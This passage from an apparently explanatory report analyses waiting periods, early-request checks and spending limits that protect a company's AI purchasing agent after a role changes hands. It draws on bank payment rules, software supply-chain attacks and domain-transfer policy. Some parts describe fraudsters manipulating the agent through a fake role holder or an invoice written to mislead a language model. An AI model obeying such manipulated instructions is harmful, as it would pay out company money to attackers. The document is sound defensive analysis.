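In this example, the best waiting period gets longer as discovery slows, up to a maximum of about 15 hours. If discovery is slower still, the best wait gets shorter. Better notices help much more than fine adjustments to the wait. Reducing the average discovery time from 12 hours to four halves the expected cost of a change.

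The *p* in the formula should be the fraud rate that remains after the other controls. Suppose, as before, that both of the year's expected frauds target the 20 changes involving high-risk roles, a fraud rate of 10%. Two careful approvers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 miss 12% of those frauds, which leaves a rate of about 1.2%. With discovery in 12 hours, the best wait is about 17 hours. Over the 20 changes, that wait costs about $17,000 a year and prevents an expected $36,000 in losses.

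Frauds that deceive two directors are probably harder for everyone else to spot. If discovery takes 24 hours, a wait of about 17 hours is still best, but it stops half of the remaining frauds instead of three-quarters. The expected saving drops to $24,000, which still exceeds the cost.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that someone is as likely to discover a fraud at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon. A 14-hour wait that starts at six on Friday evening ends at eight on Saturday morning, probably before anyone has read the notice, so the company should count only working hours. If no one discovers fraud outside working hours and delay costs nothing then, the same calculation gives 14 working hours, or nearly two working days.

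It also assumes that someone would eventually notice every fraud. Suppose instead that nobody would ever notice a share *u* of them. The best wait becomes

*T* = *d* · ln((1 − *u*)*pL*/(*cd*))

With discovery in 12 hours and the original 1% fraud rate, the best waiting period falls from 14 hours to about 10 if 30% of frauds are undetectable, and to zero if 70% are. Waiting longer doesn't help catch fraud that nobody would notice, so the company shouldn't lengthen the wait out of fear of it.

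The best wait depends on the fraud rate, *p*, which nobody knows with much confidence. Doubling *p* to 2% raises the best wait to about 23 hours, while halving it to 0.5% lowers the wait to six. At 0.3% or below, the formula gives a wait of zero. The formula can help a company choose between a wait of hours and one of weeks, but it isn't precise enough to justify choosing 14 hours over 16.

The harm from delay also varies. An afternoon without a finance director may do almost no harm until a supplier's deadline passes. A wait that ends before Hale leaves does almost none, so weighing the harm matters mainly when the post is already empty.

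### How British banks delay suspicious payments

British banks use a delay that applies only to suspicious payments. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, cover payments in pounds within the United Kingdom that the payer starts. A bank may delay such a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to cause it. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.

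The bank can hold the payment only until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, normally by the end of the next business day. It must also cover any charges and interest the payer owes because of the delay, even if the payment was genuine.

The financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024) explains how banks should use this power. A bank may hold the money only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. Once it has established that the payment should go ahead, it must pay at once rather than wait for the fourth day to end. The FCA also warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.

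Banks and others who responded to the regulator's consultation pointed out that a victim may trust the fraudster enough to go to another bank if the first one refuses the payment. Contacting a deceived payer again may therefore just produce the same mistaken instruction. A manipulated chief executive may likewise confirm a bad appointment, so notice of an appointment has to reach people who haven't heard the fraudster's story.

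The guidance doesn't report how many frauds the delays prevented. The regulator planned to collect data from banks, including how long they held each payment and whether they eventually made it. A business should check whether it has this protection because, unless it is very small, it can agree with its bank that the delay rules won't apply to its payments.

The invented company can borrow the idea of a longer wait for suspicious cases. Suppose a quick screen flags 60% of frauds and 10% of genuine changes. With the original 1% fraud rate and discovery in 12 hours, the formula sets a wait of about 35 hours for flagged changes and about five for the others. The average wait falls from 14 hours to eight, and the expected cost per change falls from $1,322 to about $1,000. The screen's accuracy is assumed here, so the company would have to measure its own.

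### How quickly malicious software comes to light

The evidence on discovery times is better for software. Programmers rely on packages, which are components that other people write and update. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and projects that already trust the package may install it automatically, much as a role-tracking agent obeys a new holder. Many projects now use a "cooldown", a set time that a new version must have been public before they install it.

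William Woodruff looked at ten attacks of this kind in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). A critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), quotes his finding that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. He concluded that a seven-day wait would have prevented the vast majority from reaching users, and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one.

Some attacks are discovered much faster. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, on the npm registry. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that npm received an alert about four hours later and removed the malicious versions within another hour. By then, the attackers had stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers. Waiting one day before installing a new version would have protected anyone who did so.

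Woodruff himself called his sample very small. It includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it can't tell us how many remain hidden.

Current practice doesn't settle how long a waiting period should be. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the waiting feature in Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing package updates, and identified 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. Of the general waits still in place at the end of the study, 64.3% lasted seven days. But warnings from security-checking tools had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. At least one such tool flags waits shorter than seven days by default, so the popularity of seven days may reflect the tools' settings more than any measurement.

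Waiting periods in other tools vary widely. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists two hours for automatic extension updates in the code editor VS Code and 21 days for updates proposed by the security company Snyk. The programmer Simon Willison noted in July 2026 that Dependabot's default had changed to three days.

### What happens if everyone waits

Critics of cooldowns argue that they protect only a minority who wait while others go first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, who install the malicious version, suffer the damage and raise the alarm. If everybody waited a week, an attack that only its victims would notice might begin a week later.

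According to the reply to Woodruff, his figures come from a time when attackers could expect many people to update quickly, and attackers may behave differently once waiting is normal. They could also falsely report a security flaw in the old version so that users rush to install the malicious "fix". This is plausible because Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait. In the invented company, an attacker could try to avoid the wait by claiming that the business needs a new finance director today, so urgent handovers need a procedure agreed in advance.

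The objection is weaker where somebody inspects new versions without installing them. Automated scanners can do this during the wait, and the free-rider essay supports giving them more time. It proposes that the registry hold every new version in a public queue and notify the package's maintainers. In most attacks the maintainers never authorised the release, so the notice alone could expose the attack.

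If thousands of projects use the same software package, another project may discover an attack first. The invented company's purchasing agent lacks this advantage, because no other company will follow the false finance director's instructions first and expose the fraud. How quickly the company discovers the fraud depends on its own notices, so it shouldn't expect a seven-day wait copied from software to work as well.

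The proposed queue also has the practical advantage that the registry enforces the wait for everyone. With separate settings, a programmer can accidentally bypass the wait by installing a package outside the project's configuration. The company should likewise enforce its waiting period in the role record and the payment system, not in each agent's instructions.

A company could easily repeat two mistakes seen in software tools. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default: 4" where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4", so the wait appeared in the settings but delayed nothing. The company should test its own waiting period with a dummy appointment. Dependabot can also start the wait too early. For one type of component, Nesbitt explains, it counts from when the author committed the code, not from its release, so a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday passes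 a seven-day check. Forged board minutes with last month's date would also pass if the company counted from that date. The company should instead start the clock when the software logs the announcement and sends the notices.

### An attacker who can wait for years

A waiting period does little to stop someone who earns a position through real work and abuses it later. The best-known example is xz Utils, a small but critical file-compression package. An attacker using a false identity worked on it for roughly two to three years, according to *patch fast let it bake*, and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 the attacker hid a back door in the package that could let intruders into computers through SSH, a common remote-login program. A Microsoft engineer found it almost by accident while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

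The reply to Woodruff puts the time to discovery at five weeks, so a 14-day cooldown would not have stopped this release. It also raises the question of whether slower adoption would have reduced the number of people exposed or only postponed the discovery. The engineer noticed the slow logins because a computer was running the new version. If everyone had waited, nobody would have seen them until the wait ended.

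A waiting period on the appointment would probably have failed too, even if it had lasted a year. The maintainer had really agreed to make the attacker a release manager, and the attacker had years of useful work to show, so nobody was likely to object.

The equivalent in the invented company is an accomplice who joins the finance department, works well for two years and becomes finance director through a proper vote. Hale and the directors would receive their notices and see nothing wrong. The company would then depend on limits that apply however long someone has held the role, such as a second approval for every large payment to a new payee.

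## Checking requests made soon after a change of holder

Someone who takes over a role by fraud usually wants to use it before anyone finds out. An attacker who becomes finance director on Monday could lose the post on Wednesday, when Hale, the real finance director, gets off a long flight and reads a notice saying she has retired. A large payment on Tuesday is therefore worth more to the attacker than one planned for next month. In an early-request check, the company looks more closely at requests that could do serious damage if they are made in the days or weeks after a change of holder.

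Checking early requests is most useful when someone has obtained a real appointment through manipulation, because such an appointment can pass all the other controls. The new holder's requests to the agent may then be the first visible sign of trouble.

### The rule step by step

Ordinary software should apply the rule after the agent makes a request and before the payment system acts on it. The software needs six facts: the time since the change of holder, the size of the request, whether the company could undo its effect, whether the payee or recipient is new, whether the request departs from past practice, and whether it alters the controls.

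1. **Does the request alter the controls?** It might add an approver, shorten a waiting period or switch off the agent's logs. If so, refuse it, however long Byrne has been in post. She can still propose the change through the procedure that needs two approvals.
2. **Is the window over?** If so, proceed under the company's normal rules.
3. **Could the company undo the effect within a day at little cost?** If so, proceed.
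4. **How many warning signs are there?** The signs are a new payee or recipient, an amount larger than any the role approved for similar purchases in the past year, and a departure from past practice, such as paying before the goods arrive. With no signs, proceed. With one, ask. With two or more, hold.

To "ask" means to put a factual question to someone other than the new holder who would know the answer. The warehouse manager, for example, knows whether the company ordered new shelves. To "hold" means to stop the payment until a director has examined and released it. If nobody answers a question within a working day, the payment is held. Asking Byrne herself helps only if somebody else is using her account, because she would say yes if she were an accomplice.

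| Byrne's request on her third day | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 to the usual packaging supplier | Proceed | Familiar payee, amount and purpose |
| $18,000 to the same supplier at a new bank account | Ask | A new account counts as a new payee |
| $14,000 to a new shelving supplier | Ask | New payee |
| $90,000 in advance to a new consultancy | Hold | New payee, unusual amount and early payment |
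| Stop sending the board the agent's weekly report | Refuse | Alters the controls |

Byrne has no history as finance director, so the software compares her requests with the role's history, which is mostly Hale's. An attacker who has read that history can keep each request within the usual range, for example by splitting $90,000 into six payments of $15,000. The software should add up everything that new payees receive during the window. A language model could spot an odd invoice and add a warning sign, but it should never be able to remove a warning sign, because the attacker may have written the invoice to mislead it.

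### A replacement card after a change of address

American card issuers have followed a rule of this kind for years. A thief can tell the issuer that a customer has moved, then ask for a replacement card, which is sent to the thief's address. The two requests are suspicious only in combination. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identity Theft Rules* (2007) therefore require the issuer to check the address if a request for an additional or replacement card arrives shortly after the change, a period that must cover at least the first 30 days.

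The issuer can't send the card until it has assessed whether the change of address is valid. It can notify the cardholder of the request, either at the former address or through another channel they had already agreed to use, and provide a reasonable way to report a false change promptly. Or it can use the methods in its own identity-theft programme. If the issuer validated the new address when the customer reported the move, a later card request needs no further check.

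Sending the notice to the former address works well because a customer whose address was falsely changed still lives there and will receive it. If the customer really has moved, the notice may not reach them, but that does no harm. The issuer must also send the notice separately from regular correspondence. The rule doesn't require the customer to reply, so the notice doesn't protect a victim who is travelling or ignores it.

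In the invented company, a notice to Hale would help less once she has retired, because she can't tell whether Byrne's payments are sensible. Notices about unusual early requests should therefore go to the directors and to the staff who would recognise a bad payment.

The guidelines attached to the rules list 26 examples of warning signs. One is a request for a phone or for extra authorised users soon after a change of address. The equivalent in a handover would be a new finance director who gives an assistant the power to approve payments soon after taking over. The suggested responses include monitoring the account, closing it, or deciding that no response is warranted. A parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations covers cards that national banks issue. These rules set out what issuers must do but don't measure how much fraud the checks prevent.

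### Asking whether a phone number has just moved

A bank can guard against SIM swapping by asking a phone company whether a customer's number has recently moved to a new SIM card. Securelist's *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* describes how banks and phone companies in Mozambique set up such a check in the late 2010s.

When a customer tried to make an online payment, the bank sent the mobile operator the customer's phone number and a period of 24 to 72 hours. The operator replied "true" if the number had moved to a new SIM card within that period and "false" if it hadn't. The bank let the payment through if the reply was "false"; otherwise it blocked the payment and could ask for more proof. Most banks blocked payments for 48 hours after a SIM swap, and others for 72. Thieves typically tried to transfer money within minutes, before the victim could recover the number, and the banks expected victims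 to contact the operator within two or three days. Some banks let customers who had changed their own SIM card prove it in person at a branch.

Before the check, Mozambique's largest bank had an average of 17.2 cases of SIM-swap fraud a month. Securelist reports almost no cases afterwards at the banks that adopted it. This is the most encouraging result for any early-request check described here, but it only compares the same banks before and after, and other measures may have contributed. Hijackings of WhatsApp accounts also increased, so some of the crime seems to have moved there.

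The evidence from Kenya is weaker. Commsrisk, a website about risks in the telecoms business, reports a claim that a similar check reduced attempted fraud by more than 75%. It also reports that the security chief of Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, warned that the biggest leak is internal. The check depends on the date in the operator's records, so an employee who could alter that date could hide a swap. In the invented company, anyone who could backdate Byrne's entry in the role record could end her window early.

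CAMARA, an industry project, has since standardised the check so that banks can query different operators in the same way. Orange's *SIM Swap 1.0.0* documents two operations. "Retrieve-date" returns the time of the last swap, and "check" reports whether one occurred within a chosen number of hours. Deutsche Telekom's *Vonage SIM Swap API* documents an earlier version, in which a bank could look back between 1 and 2,400 hours (100 days), with a default of 240 hours (ten days).

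In this system, Orange counts a replacement card, a move to another phone company, a new subscription and the activation of a second card for the same number as swaps. The invented company also has to decide carefully which events start its window. A new phone or account for Hale should start one, even though she remains finance director. The company's role record could offer the same two operations, so that the payment system can check whether a role changed hands recently without access to anyone's personnel details.

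### What the phone checks show about false alarms

Newer figures come from GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, which has an interest in promoting the check. Its *UK bank detects SIM swaps at scale in real time* (2025) covers 3.1 million checks for one unnamed bank in March 2024. In 87% of them, the number had not moved to a new SIM in the previous 21 days. About 1% found a recent swap, and around 12% returned "unknown", usually because the number was invalid or unreachable.

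That makes roughly 31,000 flags and 372,000 unknowns. If the bank had treated every unknown as a swap, it would have had 13 times as many cases to handle. The invented company would face the same problem if its role record were often unavailable. When the record can't supply a date, the company could ask about large payments to new payees and let routine payments continue.

GSMA says the bank could have avoided up to £930,000 in losses that month, or 310 fraud attempts worth £3,000 each, if 1% of the flags were fraud attempts. The 1% is an assumption, and under it 99 of every 100 flagged customers would have had a new SIM card for an innocent reason. GSMA's *Itaú Bank combats payment scams* (2025) reports that one operator in Brazil, Claro, processed three million checks in the same month. It says Itaú's customers are less vulnerable to fraud but gives no before-and-after fraud figures. The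 British and Brazilian cases show that such checks can run quickly on a very large scale, but not how much fraud they stop.

### How long attackers waited in known takeovers

A two-day check may suit a stolen phone number, because the owner soon notices that the phone has stopped working, but it may not suit the takeover of a software project.

| Software | Change of control | Abuse | Time between them |
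|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, 2020 | Seller announced the sale | Another developer exposed malicious updates | About 13 days |
| QuickLens, 2026 | 1 February | 17 February | 16 days |
| event-stream, 2018 | New maintainer's first changes, 4 September | 5 October | 31 days |
| The Great Suspender, 2020 | June | Suspect update in October | About four months |
| Essential Plugin portfolio, 2025–26 | Early 2025 | Back door added in August 2025, activated in April 2026 | More than a year until activation |

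QuickLens was a Chrome extension with 7,000 users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its original functions kept working after the malicious update, so users had little reason to suspect anything. The extension fetched its harmful code from an outside server every five minutes. That code never appeared in the source files, so a reviewer would have seen only a harmless-looking function that creates images. ShotBird, another extension from the same developer, also became malicious within weeks of changing owners.

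The timing for the Nano extensions comes from WLUG's *Adblockers Installed 300,000 Times Are Malicious and Should Be Removed Now*, a repost of a 2020 news report. It covers the time until the abuse was exposed, so the abuse began earlier. According to PortSwigger's *Popular software changed to collect user info by new owners*, the seller no longer controlled the Chrome listings and could only warn users to stop using the extensions. In the invented company, the board keeps the power to suspend Byrne, so it doesn't depend on Hale to repair a bad handover.

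According to CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, the new maintainer of The Great Suspender, also a Chrome extension, did nothing for a couple of months, then released an update without the change notes and version label that users expected. This departure from past practice made some users suspicious before anyone needed to understand the code.

### A harmless first request

The event-stream case shows why the company should check what an early request makes possible later. Nearly 4,000 other software packages depended on event-stream, but its author had largely stopped working on it. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) describes what happened after the author gave a volunteer the right to publish new versions.

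The volunteer's first changes, on 4 September 2018, were harmless. On 9 September the volunteer made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which was also harmless at the time. A new version of flatmap-stream released on 5 October contained malicious code, which people who installed event-stream then received too. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the code targeted a bitcoin wallet called Copay and had no effect anywhere else, which helps explain why it stayed hidden. The package registry removed the code on 26 November, 52 days after its release.

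The volunteer added the dependency on the fifth day, and the attack then needed no further change to event-stream. A 30-day window starting with the first changes would have covered that request but closed just before the malicious code appeared. In the invented company, Byrne could similarly add a supplier in her first week with a $300 order and approve a $90,000 invoice from it in her sixth. A payee she adds during the window should therefore count as new until someone else has confirmed that it supplies what it claims to.

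The buyer of the Essential Plugin portfolio, more than 30 add-ons for WordPress websites, waited much longer. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that the buyer paid a six-figure sum for the add-ons, which had a combined 400,000 installations. Taylor's *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker* (2026) dates the purchase to early 2025 and the back door to August of that year. Anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026) says the back door lay dormant for eight months.

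A window of a few weeks would not have covered that August, but the buyer's first change to the code contained the back door. If the rule had required a review of a new owner's first change, whenever it came, that code would have been reviewed months before the damage. Step 2 of the company's rule should therefore keep the window open for each kind of dangerous request until the set time has passed and the holder has made at least one request of that kind that went through the check. An attacker can still send one innocent request of each kind and wait for the window to close, so some limits have to be permanent.

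### Choosing the window

The known takeovers don't give a single best length for the checking window. A 14-day window would have covered the abuse of the Nano extensions but missed the QuickLens update by two days. These are also only the cases that somebody discovered, so they don't show how many sales of extensions and plugins were honest, or how many new owners are still waiting to misuse what they bought.

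They do suggest that the window should depend on how soon a victim would object. Thieves who steal a phone number must act quickly because its owner will soon notice. The software buyers could take their time because the previous owners had agreed to the transfer. By the same reasoning, 14 days is generous for a faked appointment if Hale and her colleagues receive notices. An appointment obtained by manipulation may never provoke an objection, so a high-risk role warrants 30 days or more. The 30 days in the card rule are a legal minimum for a different kind of fraud, so the company should treat that number as a starting point.

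### How many flags will be wrong

In the running example, roles change holder 200 times a year. If each new holder makes five requests in the first fortnight, the company receives 1,000 early requests a year. Suppose both of the year's fraudulent holders get past every other control and each makes one fraudulent request. Checking all 1,000 requests at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, to find two frauds.

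A narrower rule might flag 60 requests and catch both frauds. Checking those takes ten hours, but 58 of the 60 flags are false alarms, so only one in 30 is right. This happens even though the rule correctly leaves 94% of genuine requests alone. Let *b* be the share of requests that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds that the rule flags, and *f* the share of genuine requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

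*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at 0.2%, *s* at 100% and *f* at about 5.8%, the result is 3.3%. For half of the flags to be right, the rule could flag only two of the 998 genuine requests. A rule based on new payees and large amounts is unlikely to achieve that, because honest new holders approve both.

Checking the flagged requests is worthwhile even though only one flag in 30 is correct, because the company spends five hours, or $250 at $50 an hour, for each $200,000 fraud it stops. Even checking all 1,000 requests would cost far less than the frauds. A warning sign that flagged another 100 requests would add about $830 in checking costs and pay for itself if it raised the chance of catching each fraud by 0.2 percentage points.

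Reviewers' attention is the scarcer resource. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in systems of many agents. Suppose a reviewer with 60 requests catches 80% of the bad ones, like the careful approvers in the earlier example, while a reviewer with 1,000 approves by habit and catches 13.6%. The narrow rule then prevents an expected $320,000 in losses, and checking everything prevents about $54,000. These catch rates come from other settings, so the company can't rely on the exact difference, but the example shows how a broader check could stop less fraud than a narrow one.

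As the other controls improve, a smaller share of flags is correct. If those controls stop nine frauds in ten, only one flag in about 300 is correct, and the reviewer sees a real fraud once every five years. Few people would stay suspicious for that long, so the question in an "ask" should have a factual answer. After years of honest requests, a person can still easily answer "Did you order these shelves?" properly, but may say no to "Does this look suspicious?" out of habit.

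### Limits that loosen in steps

The company can also limit what any new holder can do alone and relax the limit over time, so no one has to judge whether a particular request looks odd. The Mozambican banks used an extreme version: they set the limit at zero for two or three days after a swap, then allowed full access. A company could raise the limit in smaller steps.

| Time since Byrne took up the post | Total she can approve alone for new payees |
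|---|---|
| First week | $20,000 |
| Second week | $60,000, including the first week's payments |
| After two weeks | No special limit |

A payment that takes the running total above the limit needs a director's approval as well as Byrne's, so splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't help an attacker.

To see what the steps are worth, suppose a fraudulent holder takes as much as possible at the start of each stage, up to $200,000 in total. As in the calculation for the waiting period, discovery is equally likely at any moment, and it takes five days on average. The fraud then has a 25% chance of reaching the second week and a 6% chance of reaching the third. The expected loss is about

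$20,000 + 0.25 × $40,000 + 0.06 × $140,000 = $38,400

An attacker who took nothing until the limit ended would do worse, with an expected gain of only about $12,000, because the company would usually discover the fraud first. Limits, like waiting periods, mainly give people time to notice the fraud, so if discovery takes 30 days on average, the expected loss under the same limits rises to about $139,000.

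Limits on money also don't cover requests that don't involve payments. Byrne could release the personnel files without spending a dollar, so the company still needs the rule's "ask", "hold" and "refuse" for personal data and for changes to the controls. For payments, it makes sense to use both methods, because the limit caps the damage from a fraud that nobody flags, and the flags draw attention to odd requests below the limit.

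### New holders with good reasons to change things

A new finance director may have good reasons to act quickly. The board may have chosen Byrne because Hale's suppliers were too expensive, in which case her first requests should depart from past practice. The rule will flag her requests more often than those of a successor who changes nothing, and she may feel that the company hired her but doesn't trust her. Her staff may also find it awkward to answer questions about their new manager's payments.

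This objection is fair, but the card rule's option to validate a change in advance partly addresses it. When the board appoints Byrne, it can agree on a list of changes it expects her to make in her first month, such as replacing a named supplier or moving the payroll to a named bank. The company secretary stores the list with the appointment, including each payee's account number and a maximum amount. Requests that match the list can proceed without a question. An entry such as "modernise purchasing" would be useless because almost any fraudulent request could match it.

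The list must come from the board through a confirmed channel, not from a document that Byrne supplies. Even then, an attacker who manipulated the board into the appointment might also have manipulated it into approving a payee. Someone who took no part in those decisions should therefore check the bank account of any new payee on the list before the first large payment.

The company can also reduce friction by applying the rule to every new holder and explaining it before they start, so that they don't take a question as an accusation. Many urgent requests will pass the checks anyway. If Byrne wants to pause a doubtful payment on her first morning, she can normally do so under step 3, because the company can release the payment later that day.

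Some warning signs will still cause more trouble than they are worth. A sign that flags nearly every new holder barely helps to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate one, and the company can replace it with a narrower sign, such as a new payee whose bank account is less than a month old. The company shouldn't drop a sign merely because it has never caught a fraud, since real cases are so rare that several years without a catch prove little.

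## What the controls cost, and what to do when a handover is urgent

The controls fall mostly on honest people. For every thief that the invented company slows down, it also slows down 99 people like Byrne.

The $50 an hour used so far for that delay is an average, and a few handovers probably account for most of the harm. At that rate, a wait of 14.4 hours costs $720. The average would be the same if 190 of the year's 200 handovers cost nothing and the other ten cost $14,400 each because a discount lapsed or a supplier cancelled an order. In that case, a quick route for those ten would save up to $144,000, while cutting an hour from every wait would save about $10,000.

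The company can avoid some of the stalled work if, before Hale retires, the agent lists the large payments due in the next fortnight and she approves the ones she is satisfied with. The agent can then make those payments on time while Byrne waits.

The ways people get round the controls are harder to see. A departing manager might give her successor her password, so that the role record still shows the old holder and no check starts. Staff might split a $14,000 invoice into two of $7,000 so that neither needs the missing finance director's approval. They mean no harm, but the company can no longer tell their behaviour from an attack.

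### How much checking people will put up with

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort a rule took against the benefit they saw in it, and they were willing to make only a limited amount of effort. The paper introduced the idea of a "compliance budget" to describe this limit. Every rule draws on the same budget, so a tedious check on new role holders could make people careless about an unrelated rule.

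Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. Some employees cared about security but found the official rules unworkable, so they devised their own substitutes. The manager who hands over her password may likewise believe she is being responsible, because she gives it only to the person the board chose.

Both studies rely on what employees told interviewers, and neither concerns changes of role holder. They give no number of minutes after which people stop cooperating. But if each person has their own budget, the company should look at who does the checking as well as the total time. Confirming 200 changes a year at half an hour each takes 100 hours. If many managers shared the work, few would notice it, but a single personnel officer would spend two and a half weeks on it and have good reason to start skimping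 on the checks.

### The 60-day lock on domain names

The best-documented case of a wait being withdrawn comes from domain names. Customers register a name such as example.com through a company called a registrar. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, sets the rules for moving a name from one registrar to another. Under one of these rules, a domain can't move to another registrar for 60 days after a change to the customer's name, organisation or email address. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to kill off 60-day domain transfer lock*, explains that the lock was meant to stop thieves from moving stolen names to disreputable registrars, where the victims would struggle to recover them.

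The new registrant controls the domain from the first day, and the lock blocks only one use of that control. The lock is therefore more like the limits on a new finance director's early requests than like a wait before Byrne can give any orders.

A working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for domains such as .com, reviewed the rules. GNSO's *Final Report on the Transfer Policy Review Policy Development Process* (2025) recommends abolishing the lock, which the group considered more a source of frustration than of proven security. Customers didn't understand it and couldn't get it removed. It also obstructed company mergers, after which the new owner of many domains often wants to move them all to one registrar.

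The evidence on theft was limited. Between September 2020 and October 2023, ICANN's compliance department received 205 complaints about unauthorised changes of registrant. It closed 169 as invalid and sent 42 to the registrar concerned (these published figures add up to 211, not 205). It received another 780 complaints about unauthorised moves between registrars and forwarded 88 of them. The group considered these numbers low given how many domains exist. But victims may have complained only to their registrar, and when the group asked for registrars' own figures, it didn't get them.

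An effective lock would also keep thefts low, so the complaints can't show that the lock was useless. Some registrars let customers opt out, so the group might have learned more by checking whether thieves moved unlocked domains more often than locked ones, though customers who opt out may differ in other ways.

The stronger argument for abolition was that people were getting round the lock. The policy let a "designated agent" approve changes for the registrant. Registrars commonly took this role themselves and opted out of the lock on the customer's behalf, which in the group's view left the lock with little or no security value. A thief who had taken over an account could also opt out before changing the registrant. A help page from Turbify, which sells domain names, advises customers to move the domain before changing their details, and its staff can release the lock for customers who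 changed their details first.

### What replaced the lock

Under the new policy, the registrar must notify the registrant within 24 hours of a change, explaining which details changed and how to reverse the change. If the email address changed, the notice goes to the old address. Notices are on by default, but a registrar may let customers opt out after warning them of the consequences.

The group also dropped the requirement for the old and new registrants to confirm a change beforehand. It argued that confirmation doesn't prevent theft when the thief already controls the registrant's email. That is a good argument against confirmation by email, but it also applies to the notice, which the thief could delete. Registrars may also send a text message, but they don't have to.

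The group kept waits at two other points. A domain must stay with its registrar for 30 days (720 hours) after its first registration and after each move between registrars. These waits replace 60-day restrictions that registrars applied inconsistently. Both leave time to discover card fraud, and the second also stops thieves from moving a domain through several registrars in quick succession. However, the second wait starts only after the first move, so a victim may have to recover the domain from a registrar that the thief chose. The old lock would have kept the domain with its existing registrar if nobody had opted out.

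GNSO also points to stronger security for the codes that authorise a move, and to the removal of registrants' contact details from public view. Members of the group had noticed fewer reports of theft since registrars began hiding those details in 2018, but the evidence was only anecdotal.

The working group reached full consensus on all 47 of its recommendations, and the GNSO council approved them unanimously in March 2025. The 11 submissions covered in ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) showed more disagreement. Leap of Faith Financial Services urged the board to reject the group's report, objecting that registrars dominated the group and that it had dismissed the company's proposal for a different way of transferring domains. Registrars do have an interest in fewer customer complaints, and they held the theft figures that the group lacked. The registrars' own association supported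 the report but worried that a registrant might now be able to change its contact details during a dispute. ICANN replied that its dispute rules already prevent this.

The proposal then waited more than a year for ICANN's board. ICANN's *Agenda* (2026) lists it for the board meeting of 7 June 2026, and OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap* reports that the board has adopted it. OpenSRS, which supplies domain resellers, welcomed the decision and considers the old process more of a burden than a benefit. Adoption alone doesn't end the 60-day lock, because another team must now write the binding policy.

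The invented company can avoid ICANN's difficulty by collecting evidence from the start. For each waiting period, it should record whether anyone objected, how long after the notice, and whether the objection was right. It could also make a few dummy appointments a year to measure how long people take to notice a false one.

### A year of the running example

With a 1% fraud rate and discovery in 12 hours, the best wait is about 14.4 hours. Applying it to all 200 changes costs about $144,000 a year and stops 70% of frauds, which cuts expected fraud losses from $400,000 to $120,000. The company is $136,000 better off, but only because fraud is so common in the example. The wait pays for itself only if the company would otherwise suffer at least one $200,000 fraud a year.

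Confirmation costs much less. Suppose each change takes 30 minutes of staff time to confirm and five to approve. That comes to 117 hours a year, or about $5,800 at $50 an hour. As before, the new holder waits two hours for the confirmation, which adds $20,000. Suppose also that these checks stop nine frauds in ten.

| Yearly cost | No controls | Wait only | Confirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
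| Delay | $0 | $144,000 | $20,000 | $144,000 |
| Staff time | $0 | $0 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Expected fraud | $400,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $264,000 | $65,800 | $161,800 |

The last column has no extra delay for confirmation because the confirmation takes place during the wait. The table leaves out workarounds, which would probably add the most to the two columns with a long wait.

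### How the controls replace one another

Using both controls costs the company $96,000 a year more than using confirmation alone, because the wait would prevent another $28,000 in fraud but add $124,000 in delay costs. The formula that gave a wait of 14.4 hours now gives zero. Waiting saves money only if *pL*, the expected loss from one change, exceeds *cd*, which here is $50 an hour × 12 hours, or $600. Confirmation cuts the fraud rate from 1% to 0.1%, which reduces *pL* from $2,000 to $200. Even if confirmation stopped only 70% of frauds, *pL* would fall to $600, which is too low to justify waiting.

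By contrast, if the company already has the wait, adding confirmation still saves $108,000 in fraud for $5,800 in staff time. It therefore makes sense to introduce the cheap controls first, then check whether the expensive ones would still prevent enough fraud to justify their cost.

The calculation assumes that confirmation and the waiting period fail for unrelated reasons. But a single compromise can defeat several controls at once, and a competent attacker will look for a weakness they share.

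If both of the year's frauds target the high-risk roles, confirmation reduces the fraud rate among those roles' 20 changes from 10% to 1%. The two careful approvers from the earlier example together miss 12% of bad changes, so adding their approval lowers the rate to 0.12% if their errors are unrelated to those of the confirmation. At that rate *pL* is $240, and the best wait is zero.

Now suppose that a fraud passes confirmation only if the attacker has deceived the whole board. Osei confirms the appointment because he believes in it, and the two directors approve it for the same reason. The approvals stop none of these frauds, so 1% of the changes are still fraudulent and the formula again gives a wait of about 14 hours. Over 20 changes, that wait costs $14,400 and reduces expected losses from $40,000 to $12,000.

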